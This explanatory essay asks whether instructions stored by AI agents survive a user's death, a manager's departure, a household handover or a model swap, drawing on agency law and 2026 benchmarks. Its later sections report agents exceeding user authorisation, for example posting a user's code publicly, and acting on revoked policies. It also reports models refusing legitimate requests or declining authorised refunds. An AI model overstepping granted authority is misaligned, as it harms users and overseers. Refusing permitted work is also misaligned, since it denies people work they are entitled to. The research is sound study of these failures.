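Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Death or incompetence of customer* sets out section 4-405 of the UCC. A bank's authority to pay a customer's cheques continues after the customer dies or becomes incompetent, until the bank knows of the death, or knows that a court has ruled the customer incompetent, and has had a reasonable opportunity to act on it. Even a bank that knows of the death may, for ten days after it, pay cheques the customer wrote on or before the day of death, unless someone who claims an interest in the account orders it to stop.

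Suppose a woman gives a roofer a cheque for $600 on 1 March and dies on 3 March, and her bank learns of the death on 5 March. The bank may pay the roofer until 13 March. Her daughter can stop the cheque by telling the bank not to pay, and the bank doesn't have to check whether the daughter's claim to the money is valid. After 13 March the roofer would have to claim against the estate.

The comment justifies the knowledge rule on the grounds that a bank must obey a cheque or face liability for dishonouring it, and that no bank could check that the customer was still alive before paying each cheque. It justifies the ten days on the grounds that people usually write such cheques to pay debts already due, so there is almost never a reason to refuse them, and a claim in probate, the court process for settling an estate, would be a useless formality. If the roofer wasn't owed the money, the executor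 can still recover it from him.

This allowance covers only cheques that the customer had already written. Compared with a subscription that an AI agent renews every month, a closer parallel to the roofer's cheque is a bill for finished work that the user had approved but the agent had not yet paid. An agent that learned of its user's death could pay bills of that kind for a few days, but it would buy nothing new and would stop if any relative asked. It makes sense that more people can stop a payment than can order one, since a mistaken payment is harder to undo than a mistaken stop.

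### German heirs and their inherited agents

German law presumes the opposite. Under section 168 of the Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, when an agent's authority ends depends on the legal relationship behind it. That relationship may be what the Code calls a mandate, an agreement to carry out a transaction for someone without pay. Under section 672, which appears in LawEuro's *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, the principal's death does not end a mandate "in case of doubt". German heirs who don't want to keep the agent therefore have to act, whereas American heirs have to act to keep one.

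Schleifenbaum (2023), in *Hereditare*, a German yearbook of inheritance law, explains that after the principal dies, the agent represents the heirs, but only over property in the estate. A son with his mother's power of attorney could pay her last electricity bill from her account, but he couldn't use the power to touch his sister's own savings, even if she is an heir. The power is useful because he can often deal with the bank or the land registry at once, when the heirs might otherwise have to wait and pay for a certificate of inheritance.

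Evidence of what the principal meant overrides the presumption. Schleifenbaum cites courts in Hamm and Munich that treated powers of attorney labelled as provision for old age as ending at death, because the need for care ended then too. This is a reason to record the purpose of a stored instruction. "Order my prescriptions" should end when the user dies, but "keep the house insured" probably shouldn't.

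Heirs protect themselves mainly by revoking the power. Each co-heir may revoke it on their own behalf, according to a 2019 report from BVR, the association of German cooperative banks. The agent can still represent the others, but co-heirs must act jointly on many transactions, so one revocation can make the whole power useless.

This doesn't help an heir who has never heard of the power. According to Schleifenbaum, the German courts don't require the agent to tell the heirs that the power exists, or to ask for their consent while acting within the mandate. That would be a bad rule for AI agents, which could run unnoticed in a dead relative's accounts. An AI agent should message a contact the user named in advance, since this takes almost no effort.

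Swiss law has the same presumption as American law. Article 405 of the *Federal Act of 30 March 1911* (droit-bilingue.ch, 1911) ends a mandate at death unless the parties agreed otherwise or the nature of the business implies otherwise. But if stopping would endanger the principal's interests, the agent must carry on until the heirs can take over. German law has a different general rule, but it imposes a similar duty for urgent work when a mandate does end. An AI agent that controls a dead user's heating should therefore leave it on to keep the pipes from freezing until the heirs can take over.

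### When a manager leaves

Under section 3.07(4) of the Restatement, a company's equivalent of death is closing down, starting to close down or having its powers suspended. A change of staff, such as the finance manager resigning, doesn't count.

DeMott also considers a menagerie owned by a company, Zoo, Inc. The company is the principal, and the buyer and the manager who gives the buyer orders are both its agents. Suppose the manager says "Buy no more horses" and then takes a job elsewhere. The ban still binds the buyer, because it was Zoo, Inc.'s ban. The next manager can lift the ban, because the duty to obey in section 8.09 also covers instructions from "persons designated by the principal", and the next manager is now one of those persons.

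In August 1978 the US Attorney General, Griffin Bell, signed an order that let certain senior officials authorise applications for wiretaps. Bell resigned, and his successor, Benjamin Civiletti, left the order in place without reissuing it. The US Department of Justice's *Attorney General—Delegation of Authority—18 U.S.C. § 2516* (1979) concludes that the order was still valid. A valid delegation continues until someone with the authority to revoke it does so, unless a law or the delegation itself sets a limit.

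The opinion relies on cases that rejected the opposite argument. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, an acting deputy attorney general signed an authorisation on 5 January 1961 for lawyers to appear before a grand jury. A new deputy took over on 21 January, and the lawyers did not file the authorisation until February. The court held that it was still valid, because otherwise each change of administration would produce "a chaotic condition" in the department. In *In re Weir*, a witness with a grant of immunity argued that the department should have reviewed the grant again before making him testify to a new grand jury. The court disagreed, although the Attorney General who had approved the grant was no longer in office.

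These cases are good support for keeping Dana's instructions in force, but Bell's order was a numbered document that Civiletti knew about and was satisfied with, while Lee may not know that the Acme permission exists. If a firm borrows this rule, it should give the new manager a list of the instructions still in force.

The rule also covers only valid delegations. This matters because a departing official may try to hold on to power. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined a March 1985 delegation of the federal personnel director's powers to an executive assistant. The next day, the deputy director appointed Donald Devine, who had just been the director, to the assistant's post. GAO had to consider whether the delegation was lawful. Similarly, Dana might have told the agent in June to accept payment orders from a private email address. If Dana had no right to give that instruction,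 Lee's arrival can't make it valid.

### Changing the names on a bank account

A company gives its bank a mandate listing the people whose signatures the bank should accept. If Dana is a signatory and leaves the company, Dana loses the power to sign new payments. Dana's departure doesn't close the account or cancel the company's direct debits, because the company is the customer. Section 4-405 of the UCC doesn't apply, since no customer has died.

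The bank may not know that Dana has left. Under section 170 of the German Civil Code, if a principal grants authority by a declaration to a third party, the authority remains in force towards that third party until the principal notifies the third party that it has ended. Section 173 removes this protection if the third party knows or ought to know that the authority has ended. The firm therefore has to tell the bank to take Dana off the list and put Lee on it, but it doesn't have to reissue the payment orders that Dana signed in May.

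AI agents also need to distinguish the power to give instructions from the instructions already given. On 30 June the agent should stop taking orders from Dana. If it also deletes everything Dana ever told it, it loses the Birch ban. If it instead leaves Dana's access open because Dana's instructions are still valid, a former employee can go on directing payments.

### Whose authority it was, and who has it now

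In all these cases, whether an instruction carries over depends on whose authority it rested on and whether the later principal holds the same authority. The shop owner's orders rested on the owner's right to spend their own money. That right has passed to the children, so they can give the buyer new authority, but under American law the buyer's old authority has ended. The Zoo, Inc. manager's orders rested on the company's authority, which the company still has.

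Someone who takes over another person's affairs doesn't necessarily get all of that person's powers. Suppose a father gives his daughter a power of attorney, and a court later appoints a guardian to manage his property. Under the model statute that NCCUSL replaced in 2006, the guardian could revoke the daughter's power just as the father could have. Section 108 of the newer Uniform Power of Attorney Act leaves that decision to the court, and the daughter's authority continues until the court ends it. The drafters wanted to respect the father's choice and to discourage people from seeking guardianship just to push out his agent. By the same reasoning, a relative who obtains the password to an old man's AI agent should not automatically be able to cancel the limits he set on it.

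At the firm, the legal principal is the same before and after 30 June, and only the person directing the agent has changed. This is how the test would apply to five instructions that Dana might have left:

| Dana's instruction | Whose authority it rested on | What happens when Lee takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Acme without asking if it is under $2,000 | The firm's, through Dana's post | It continues, subject to Lee's own approval limit |
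| Never pay Birch | The firm's, through Dana's post | It continues until Lee or someone senior lifts it |
| Ask me before paying anyone new | The firm's, through Dana's post | It continues, but "me" now means Lee |
| Pay no bonuses without the board's approval | The board's, which Dana passed on | It continues, and Lee can't lift it |
| Book my trains with my own railcard | Dana's | It ends |

Re-scoping here mostly means changing the instruction to name a role instead of a person. "Ask me" is the riskiest entry in the table if nobody changes it, because the agent might send the firm's supplier details to someone who no longer works there and treat the answer as an approval. If the software deletes the entry because Dana has left, the agent may no longer ask anyone. It should ask whoever now holds her role.

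A change in the approval limit is a harder case. Suppose the firm let Dana approve $2,000 after ten years' service but lets Lee approve only $1,000. Under the Justice Department's rule, the Acme permission still stands, because Dana had the authority to give it and nobody has revoked it. But the lower limit is evidence of what the firm wants now, and an agent that paid $1,900 on Dana's permission would be spending more than Lee can approve. The sensible course is to cut the permission to $1,000 and send larger invoices to Lee's manager, who can restore the old limit.

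The test depends on information that memory notes often lack. "Never pay Birch" looks the same in a text file whether it came from Dana or from the board. Unless the note records in what capacity Dana was speaking, Lee can't tell whether the post gives Lee the power to lift the ban. Until someone finds out, the agent should keep obeying the ban.

### An assistant that passes between members of a household

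Members of a household, unlike officers of a company, usually don't act for a continuing principal. Suppose Ana sets up an AI agent to run her home. She lets it spend $150 a week on groceries with her card, bans anything containing peanuts because her son Sam is allergic, and tells it not to show anyone her medical bills. Then she goes abroad for a year, and her brother Tom moves in to look after Sam and takes over the agent.

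The grocery permission rested on Ana's right to spend her own money, which Tom doesn't have. Moving into the house and learning the password don't give him that right. Ana may well want to keep paying for Sam's food with her card, but then she should tell the agent that Tom may place the orders. Unless she does, the agent should keep the shopping list and ask Tom for his own card.

The peanut ban should carry over for a different reason. Tom didn't give it, but it protects Sam, who still lives there. The software should record the reason with the ban, since Tom needs to know about the allergy when he cooks as well as when he shops. He might reasonably narrow the ban to food for the shared kitchen, but it shouldn't lapse just because Ana's profile has become inactive.

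The instruction about medical bills protects Ana from Tom, the later principal. Under section 8.05(2) of the Restatement, a legal agent must not pass on the principal's confidential information for a third party's purposes, and Tom is a third party with respect to Ana's bills. He can't lift the restriction just because he controls the agent. A product that hands over a whole account with its memory would break this restriction, however carefully it handled the shopping.

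Some households do share authority. Section 3.16 lets two or more people, as "coprincipals", appoint one agent for the same matter, as a couple might for the bills on a house they own together. If they separate, the German treatment of co-heirs is a useful model. Either partner could withdraw their own consent, and the agent would then stop any act that needed consent from both. The other partner could still instruct it about their own money.

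### Memory that a team shares

In a team, the earlier and later principals may be working at the same time. Several people instruct the agent, and any of them may find it acting on something a colleague said last month. Researchers have begun to test how well agents handle memory of what several people have told them, mostly by studying cases where information reaches the wrong person.

*GateMem* (2026) is a benchmark with 91 long episodes involving several parties and 2,218 hidden checkpoints. It measures whether an agent can use shared memory to help people entitled to the information, withhold it from those who aren't, and avoid bringing back what someone asked it to delete. *GateMem* found a consistent tension among these three aims across a range of memory methods and models.

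Memory can cross between users without an attack. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites 2026 work by Yang and colleagues that found leaks from benign interactions alone. The same could happen with an instruction if Priya told her team's agent to send her drafts to the client without review, and the agent then sent her teammate Omar's drafts without review too. Priya had authority only over her own drafts, so the instruction should be limited to them from the day she gives it, well before she leaves the team.

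One remedy is to attach the source to each memory. According to the same paper, a 2025 system called Collaborative Memory controls access by recording where memories came from and who may reach them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) distinguishes whether a memory can pass between agents from whether it should. It draws on contextual integrity, the idea that information suited to one setting may be improper in another. It also compares shared memory to a distributed database, which has the same problem of keeping copies consistent. For example, if Lee lifts the Birch ban in the payment agent's memory, the purchasing agent may still have a copy of the ban.

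These methods help decide who may read a memory, but they don't determine whom an instruction binds. Everyone in the firm might be allowed to read that Dana banned Birch, while only the finance manager may lift the ban. An intern's note that "we should probably stop using Birch" could be in the same store and visible to the same people without binding anyone.

A design published by Elastic, a search-software company, illustrates the gap. Each personal memory carries a user's identifier, and each user's key returns only that user's memories plus shared records that have no identifier. Elastic reports no leaks between users in a test of 168 questions. But if the firm's agent had saved the Birch ban under Dana's identifier, Lee's key wouldn't return it. The ban would stop working at the handover even though it was still in the database. If the agent had saved it as a shared record, Lee's key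 would return it, but the record would have no owner field, so Lee couldn't see who had given the ban or who could change it.

Elastic's ranking would also need adjusting. The software multiplies a shared record's score by 0.85 so that a personal memory ranks above it when the two are almost equally relevant. That suits Elastic's example, in which a customer's own history matters more than a product catalogue. But if a firm kept its payment rules among the shared records, one employee's preference could outrank them.

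When Dana leaves, Dana may ask the firm to erase personal data, and by *GateMem*'s standard the agent should not be able to recover it afterwards. If the Birch ban exists only in Dana's chat history, erasing that history also lifts the ban. The firm should copy such instructions into its own record before Dana leaves, naming the post and leaving out anything personal, so that they remain in force after the chat is deleted.

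### When a new model takes over old instructions

The principal can also stay the same while the agent changes, as when a firm replaces its AI model but keeps the memory. For human agents, section 111(b) of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act gives a successor named by the principal the same authority as the original agent, unless the power of attorney provides otherwise.

NCCUSL's comment warns principals to think before they accept that default. A man might trust his wife to make gifts from his money or change his life insurance beneficiary, and name their adult son as her successor. The son would then inherit those powers, though he may be the wrong person to hold them. The wording of the power stays the same, but a different person can now decide how much to give away and to whom.

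A new model can change the effect of an instruction in the same way. Suppose Dana told the old agent to "sort out any problems with Acme's invoices" when it could only send emails, and the new agent can also edit the supplier file and issue refunds. Or suppose the firm let the old agent choose the cheapest supplier of paper, and the new agent comes from a marketplace that earns commission on sales. Re-scoping means limiting the permission to what the old agent could do, so the new agent can email Acme but must ask before it edits the file. Prohibitions can pass to the new agent unchanged.

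The Act also assumes that the principal chose the successor, or authorised someone else to choose. A firm that tests a new model and switches to it has made a similar choice. When a provider replaces the model behind a service overnight, the firm has made no such choice, so the case for testing the old permissions on harmless examples before the new model uses them is stronger.

Unless the document says otherwise, a successor may not act until every earlier agent has died, resigned or otherwise stopped serving. A principal may name co-agents, who by default can each act alone, but the drafters advise against this because co-agents may act inconsistently. Two AI agents working from copies of the same memory could both pay Acme's September invoice. The firm should shut off the old agent's credentials before it gives the new one access to the bank.

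Under Section 111(d), a legal agent that actually knows a predecessor broke its duties must notify the principal, and can be liable for losses that notice could have prevented. Similarly, if the new model finds that the old one paid Acme $2,500 in May, despite the $2,000 cap, it should report the payment to Lee and not assume that the cap had gone up.

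## Whether an AI agent can tell that an instruction no longer holds

The law expects a shop's buyer who hears that the shop has closed to work out for herself that no more stock is needed. An AI agent in her place would have to connect the news with an old instruction, conclude that the instruction has lapsed, and act differently. Researchers tested all of these steps in 2026, but mostly with facts about people's lives and preferences, such as where someone lives or how they get to work, and only a few studied permissions.

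### A broken leg and a cycling commute

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work, and months later asks for advice about a broken leg. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer suggest the bike when planning the week's commute. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) call this an implicit conflict, which occurs when a later message makes an earlier belief wrong, given ordinary knowledge of the world, and nobody has said outright that the belief is out of date.

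Some of these conflicts concern a single fact. A user who said they lived in Seattle might later mention setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In others, like the broken leg, a change in one part of a person's life undermines a belief about another part, and the model has to infer the connection. The sale of Acme is of this second kind, because the announcement wouldn't mention Dana's permission.

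For each scenario, a language model invented a user and wrote a message that established a fact. A model playing an attacker then wrote a later message that conflicted with the fact without mentioning it, and a model acting as judge rejected pairs that were implausible or too obvious. Chao and colleagues expanded the two messages into longer chats and placed them among unrelated ones, totaling up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Human experts reviewed all 400 scenarios.

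The models answered three separate questions about each scenario. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds. Another takes the fact for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for the week, that mentions neither the old fact nor the new one.

Chao and colleagues used the chat histories to test nine models and five existing memory systems that all ran on GPT-4o mini. The table shows some of the scores, averaged over both kinds of conflict, and includes the researchers' own system, CUPMem.

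| System | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem with GPT-4o mini | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem with GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

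Conflicts that needed the extra connection were harder. When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the single-fact changes but only 69% of the others. Four of the five existing memory systems did worse than GPT-4o mini without a memory system, but GPT-4o mini had an easier task because it read a shortened history that always kept both relevant chats.

The low scores on questions that assume the old fact are the most worrying for payments. Acme's invoice doesn't ask whether Dana's permission still holds. It arrives like every earlier invoice, and the agent has to question the assumption without a prompt. (PACMI includes a check for such assumptions.)

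When new evidence arrived, LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems, found the matching old memory in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update. Both versions therefore stayed in the store. When a later question was about the old fact or assumed it, the old version usually came first in the search results.

When new information arrives, CUPMem checks whether its old memories still hold. A language model picks out what has changed, and the software looks for memories about the same subject and about anything the change might affect, so news of a house move also brings up memories about the commute. The model then labels each old memory as valid, stale, replaced or unknown. When a question comes in, the software treats only the valid memories as current and blocks assumptions that rest on the others.

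This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but CUPMem still did much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests. Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem in response to failures on their own test, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The label "unknown" would be useful for a stored permission, because the agent could stop and ask, but a ban with that label should stay in force.

STALE tests facts and habits, not authority, and its models date from early 2026 or before. Newer ones would probably score higher.

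### Knowing the new value and using the old one

An agent can also record a change correctly and still plan around the old state. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, trace part of the problem to how software checks a draft answer. The usual method compares each claim in the draft with the evidence. But if a user has moved from Seattle to Austin, a list of weekend ideas can consist entirely of Seattle outings without stating that the user lives in Seattle, so the checker has no claim to test.

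With this method, models caught between 44% and 100% of stale assumptions when the draft or the question expressed them, but only 6% to 38% in open-ended answers. GPT-5.5 caught 38% of those, and did worse when given worked examples or asked to reason step by step. A payment list also leaves such assumptions unstated. The entry "Acme, $1,900" depends on Dana's permission still being good, but a checker that reads the list finds no claim about her permission to dispute.

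Sun and He's software, StateAuditor, instead starts by having a model propose what has changed about the user and quote the old and new evidence. Ordinary code checks that each quotation comes from a single dated entry and that the new entry is later. The software then tests the draft answer against each change and can rewrite it, correct the user's assumption or ask a question. The code can establish that one message came after another, but a model still has to judge whether the later message replaces the earlier one.

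StateAuditor scored 73.6% on STALE's 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version. A control with the same evidence and as many model calls scored 69.2%, so most of the gain came from the method itself. StateAuditor showed no gain on a separate set of 120 harder cases. These results, too, concern facts and preferences.

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured what agents did with their tools, such as issuing refunds, changing software settings and making bookings. In the hardest tasks, a user agreed a value in one session, changed it in a later one, and then asked the agent to act on it. The test therefore covers facts and agreed amounts. When the agent's memory searched past sessions by meaning, the results included the latest value in 55 of these tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them and ignored it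 in the other 45%.

That agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an old model. The true rate is probably a little lower, because the scoring missed some values that the agent had reformatted. Further runs added GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and brought the study to 23,440 scored episodes. On the hardest tasks, agents with search-based memory succeeded between 30% and 95% of the time, depending on the model and the type of work. Agents whose memory was a summary that a model kept rewriting succeeded at least 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5, tested only on customer support, scored 75% with search and 100% with the summary.

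Mishra and Mishra also planted stale records in the customer-support tasks. At the higher of two rates, success fell by 25 percentage points for a design that combined search with a store of facts, and the fall remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.030). Success fell by 20 points for the fact store alone, but that fall was not significant after correction. Planting contradictory or irrelevant records had no significant effect.

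A side test on Claude Opus 4.8 was the most relevant to the question of authority. Even with full transcripts of the earlier sessions, Opus completed only 75% of the hardest refund tasks, while the three models in the main study completed all of them. Opus recalled the latest amounts but sometimes declined to pay and asked for a supervisor's approval, because it could trace the amounts only to its own confirmation messages.

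The benchmark scored this hesitation as a failure. A firm might prefer it, since a fraudster could talk an agent into a larger refund over several sessions in this way. But Opus doubted whether anyone had ever authorised the amount, which is different from noticing that a real authorisation has lapsed. The test also covered only one kind of task, and Sonnet 5 did not hesitate in the same way.

### Fifty sessions later

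In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) followed ten memory systems through simulated histories of 50 sessions, and some through 200. The histories contain facts and preferences, such as budgets, diets and project decisions. The researchers describe four ways an agent's memory gets worse: the agent loses details as it shortens its notes, confuses similar entries as they pile up, keeps supplying values that have since changed, and loses facts when someone replaces the model that maintains its memory.

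How often the agent gave outdated answers depended heavily on its memory system. With GPT-6 Luna, an agent using a system called MemoryOS gave an outdated value for 85% of the items that had changed. When the model managed its own notes, it did so for 6%. A design that repeatedly consolidates its memory lowered the rate to 4%, but by session 50 it had lost 97% of the facts in the test for lost details. According to Zhu and colleagues, this design keeps up with the latest values but loses the ones that never change.

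The ban on Birch never changes. A firm that chose the consolidating design because it rarely repeats outdated information could therefore lose its prohibitions, and nobody would notice until the agent paid Birch.

In some runs, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model halfway through. Systems that store the original text were barely affected. In one system that rewrites its memory, the switch cut the share of stored facts still in memory by 64 percentage points. A firm should therefore compare the agent's instructions before and after an upgrade.

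Users would get little warning of such losses. Accuracy fell when Zhu and colleagues replaced direct questions with tasks that depended on the same facts, such as drafting an email to "my gym". Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail.

### Overstepping an instruction that still holds

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents acted outside what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented incidents and listed, for each task, specific actions that would go beyond the instruction. A run counted if the agent took at least one of the listed actions, whether or not it did any harm. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's code there from the user's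 account.

The four models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. The rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model, its settings and the software around it. More reasoning made no overall difference. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often (14.0%, against 21.6% for the rest), but this doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and asked the user something, it overstepped before asking anything.

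In most of the tasks, the instruction was still in force and the agent did more than it allowed, as if Dana had asked for a list of Acme's invoices and the agent had paid them. The 19.2% figure is therefore not the rate at which agents rely on lapsed authority. Only one of the fourteen kinds of pressure in the tasks was an expired instruction from an earlier exchange, and Zhang and colleagues report no separate rate for it. Each run also had a five-minute limit, which left little time for anything to become out of date.

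*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests whether newer models, including GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, can tell if a request is currently authorised. Each of its 100 main tasks has two versions with the same request, and a business record makes the request legitimate in only one. To pass a task, the agent must complete the work in the legitimate version and break no rule in the other, so an agent that always refuses passes none. Fifteen tasks depend on which instruction or version of a rule governs, and thirteen on whether a delegation or a claimed identity is valid.

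The best model passed 59.8% of the pairs. The two GPT-6.2 configurations refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of the legitimate requests. The two Gemini 4 configurations did no serious harm, but in about a third of the unauthorised cases they opened a protected record before checking whether they were allowed to. Only 9.3% of violations were wrong decisions by an agent that had gathered enough evidence.

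Zhao and Lin then told four models which checks to make, without revealing the results. Success rates on twelve tasks involving protected records rose from between 30.6% and 86.1% to at least 97.2% for every model. The models could apply a rule once someone had pointed it out, but they often failed to think of it in time. This is a good reason to store the checks beside the permission. "Confirm that Acme's account number is the same as last month" should work much better than a general request to watch for outdated instructions, though it won't help with a change that nobody foresaw.

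### Permissions that somebody has revoked

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested lapsed authority more directly by loading memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. In one case, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new rule forbade it. Two of the systems, Zep's Graphiti and a non-default configuration of Mem0, returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above the new one. Across nine models, agents using these two systems took the forbidden action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%).

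This figure is weak evidence of the models' judgment. The revocation mark stayed in the database, so the models saw two conflicting rules and no sign of which was current. A new employee given both rules without dates would have the same trouble. Adding an instruction to ignore superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because the models still couldn't tell which facts those were. When the software removed revoked records before the models saw them, the rate fell to zero.

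Agents do much better when someone tells them that an instruction no longer holds. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), every model that received a visible notice of revocation during a task did not make the change.

A list of current permissions may not show what a revocation would affect. Suppose head office authorises a manager to export data, and the manager authorises an agent. Head office may also have authorised the agent directly. The agent can export the data either way, but if head office revokes the manager's authority, the agent keeps its own only if it has the direct grant. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *ResidualAuth* that, with N people or agents below the owner, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) sets of grants can look identical on a map of who can pass authority to whom, yet give different results after some future revocation. With five people or agents, that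 is at least 1,024 sets.

In their experiments, GPT-5.6 judged 30 of 32 pairs of cases correctly from the full history and none from a 256-token extract. The extracts were identical within each pair, so no model could have told the two cases apart. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, also had to keep their own running notes of grants, revocations and expiry dates. They got 57 and 61 of 96 pairs right from these notes, compared with 94 and 88 from an exact record. Models may therefore be fairly good at applying the rules but poor at keeping the records needed to apply them.

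Choi and colleagues' rules also differ from the law on departing officials. In their main tests, an agent loses its authority if that authority depended entirely on someone who has lost theirs, whereas Attorney General Bell's order remained valid after he resigned. Even with perfect records, a firm has to choose between these rules before it can tell whether Dana's permission survives.

### The agent as a source of warnings

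These results are too weak to justify making the agent the only judge of whether an instruction still holds. Even if better models make fewer mistakes, a firm can't treat the agent's silence as confirmation that Dana's permission is still valid.

The agent is still useful as one source of warnings, because it may notice things that no list of events includes, such as Acme's invoice for consulting. If it noticed half of the changes that the firm's event list missed, the yearly chance of an undetected change would fall from the 6% calculated earlier to about 3%.

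False alarms are the main drawback. If an agent doubted a third of valid permissions, roughly the lower rate at which GPT-6.2 refused legitimate requests, Lee would spend a lot of time approving ordinary invoices.

### The missing experiment

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that a person's consent may lapse long before the agent loses the permission that rested on it, and that the agent usually can't tell. None of the experiments above measures how often agents act on such a permission after weeks of other work, or what they do when a new principal takes over.

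A test could follow the Acme example. Researchers would give an agent a permission and a ban, and record who gave each one, when and in what capacity. After several weeks of simulated work, they would change one fact and send an invoice. Some changes, such as a new bank account that nobody has checked, should stop the payment, while others, such as Acme moving to a different office, should not. Pairing the cases, as Zhao and Lin did, would prevent an agent from scoring well by always asking.

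The handover needs its own pairs of cases. Lee replaces Dana and tells the agent to drop the ban on Birch. In one version, Dana imposed the ban as finance manager, so Lee may lift it. In the other, Dana was passing on a decision by the board, so Lee may not. The ban is worded the same in both versions, and only the record of who decided on it differs.

Researchers should also vary whether the news of a change appears in a message to the agent, in a mailbox it can search, or nowhere it can look. This would separate agents that misjudged what they knew from agents that had no way of knowing, a distinction that can't be drawn from Shen and colleagues' 43.1% figure.

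The scoring would have to count payments made under lapsed permissions, needless stops under valid ones, and bans that the agent wrongly dropped. It should also record whom the agent asked, since sending a question to Dana in September is a mistake too. The test would need to be large, because an agent that made no errors in 100 lapsed cases could still have a true error rate of about 3%, which is high for a firm that makes thousands of payments.

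The answer key would be the hardest part to write. People who make such decisions at work would have to say in advance which changes end which instructions, and they would sometimes disagree. In those cases the agent should get credit for asking.

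## Whether asking people again produces a real decision

An agent that stops to ask Lee about an old instruction achieves little if Lee says yes without reading the question. Revalidation means asking someone with the authority to decide whether an instruction still holds. It fails when people confirm an instruction they no longer want, or lose one they still need because they didn't answer. UK banking, American subscriptions and coding agents offer some evidence of how often this happens.

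### Ninety days in UK open banking

Open banking lets customers share their bank data with another company's app, such as one that shows accounts at several banks on one screen. Under the UK's original rules, customers had to prove their identity to the bank again at least every 90 days, or the app lost access. The check required two or more security credentials, such as a password and a fingerprint. Someone who used one app with four banks had to complete the check four times every 90 days.

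The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, wanted the security check to "prompt customers to reassess" whether they still agreed to share their data. The Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE), which set the system's technical standards, quotes this explanation in *Reducing the negative impact of 90 days re-authentication*.

Many customers didn't complete it. One trade association told the FCA that providers were losing about 20% to 40% of their customers at the 90-day mark (Duncan, 2021, *FCA 90-day rule change 'huge win' for Open Banking industry*). In mid-2020, members of the Financial Data and Technology Association (FDATA), which lobbies for financial technology firms, compiled figures ranging from 13% to 65%, depending on the business model. One provider in OBIE's paper lost about 13% of its active customers every 90 days. At that rate, it would lose about 43% of them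 in a year if nobody came back.

These numbers came from an industry that opposed the rule, and most of them don't separate customers who had finished with an app from customers who gave up on the login. Ghela Boskovich, head of FDATA Europe, gave a more revealing example in an article for The Paypers. At one firm, 32.7% of users did not reauthenticate after day 90, but more than half of them logged in to the service later. So at least 16% of the firm's users lost access to a service they apparently still wanted. Only 40% of the users who did renew did so on day 90, or about 27% of all users.

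The rule may have worked as intended for some of the users who never came back, because an app they had forgotten could no longer collect their data. But the figures can't show how many of them had made a decision. Boskovich also blames some lapses on failures in the banks' own software.

Outside the industry, the UK's business department also criticised the requirement, saying it "appears to cause attrition even among engaged consumers", according to Curinos' *FCA to overturn 90-day Open Banking quagmire*. OBIE's paper describes the harm a lapse could do. An accountant who lost access to a client's accounts might file a tax return late, and a mortgage lender might be unable to make its final check on a buyer's income if more than 90 days had passed since the offer.

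The FCA changed the rule in its policy statement *PS21/19* (2021). Bird & Bird's *The FCA sets out final rule changes* explains that banks no longer had to repeat the identity check every 90 days. Instead, a provider that collects data without the customer actively requesting it must ask the customer every 90 days whether they still consent. One answer can cover several accounts if the customer consents specifically to each. The bank may still demand a login for a good reason, such as suspected fraud.

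The old rule checked two things together, whether this was really the customer and whether the customer still wanted the app. The FCA kept the second check but made it much easier to complete, although four respondents to its consultation wanted the rule scrapped altogether, according to Verdict. Access still ends if the customer doesn't respond. According to *UK data consent changes*, a developer guide from the provider Yapily, if a user neither confirms nor declines, Yapily blocks further access after 90 days until the user acts.

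AI agents could separate the questions in the same way. Lee shouldn't need to log in to the bank again to say that the firm still wants maintenance from Acme. But if Lee's answer would release $1,900 to a new account, the firm also needs to know that the answer came from Lee.

The 2021 change also made the provider, instead of the bank, ask customers whether to renew, and the provider benefits when they say yes. The maker of an AI agent has a similar interest in keeping its product in use, so a firm should check how the product's renewal questions are worded.

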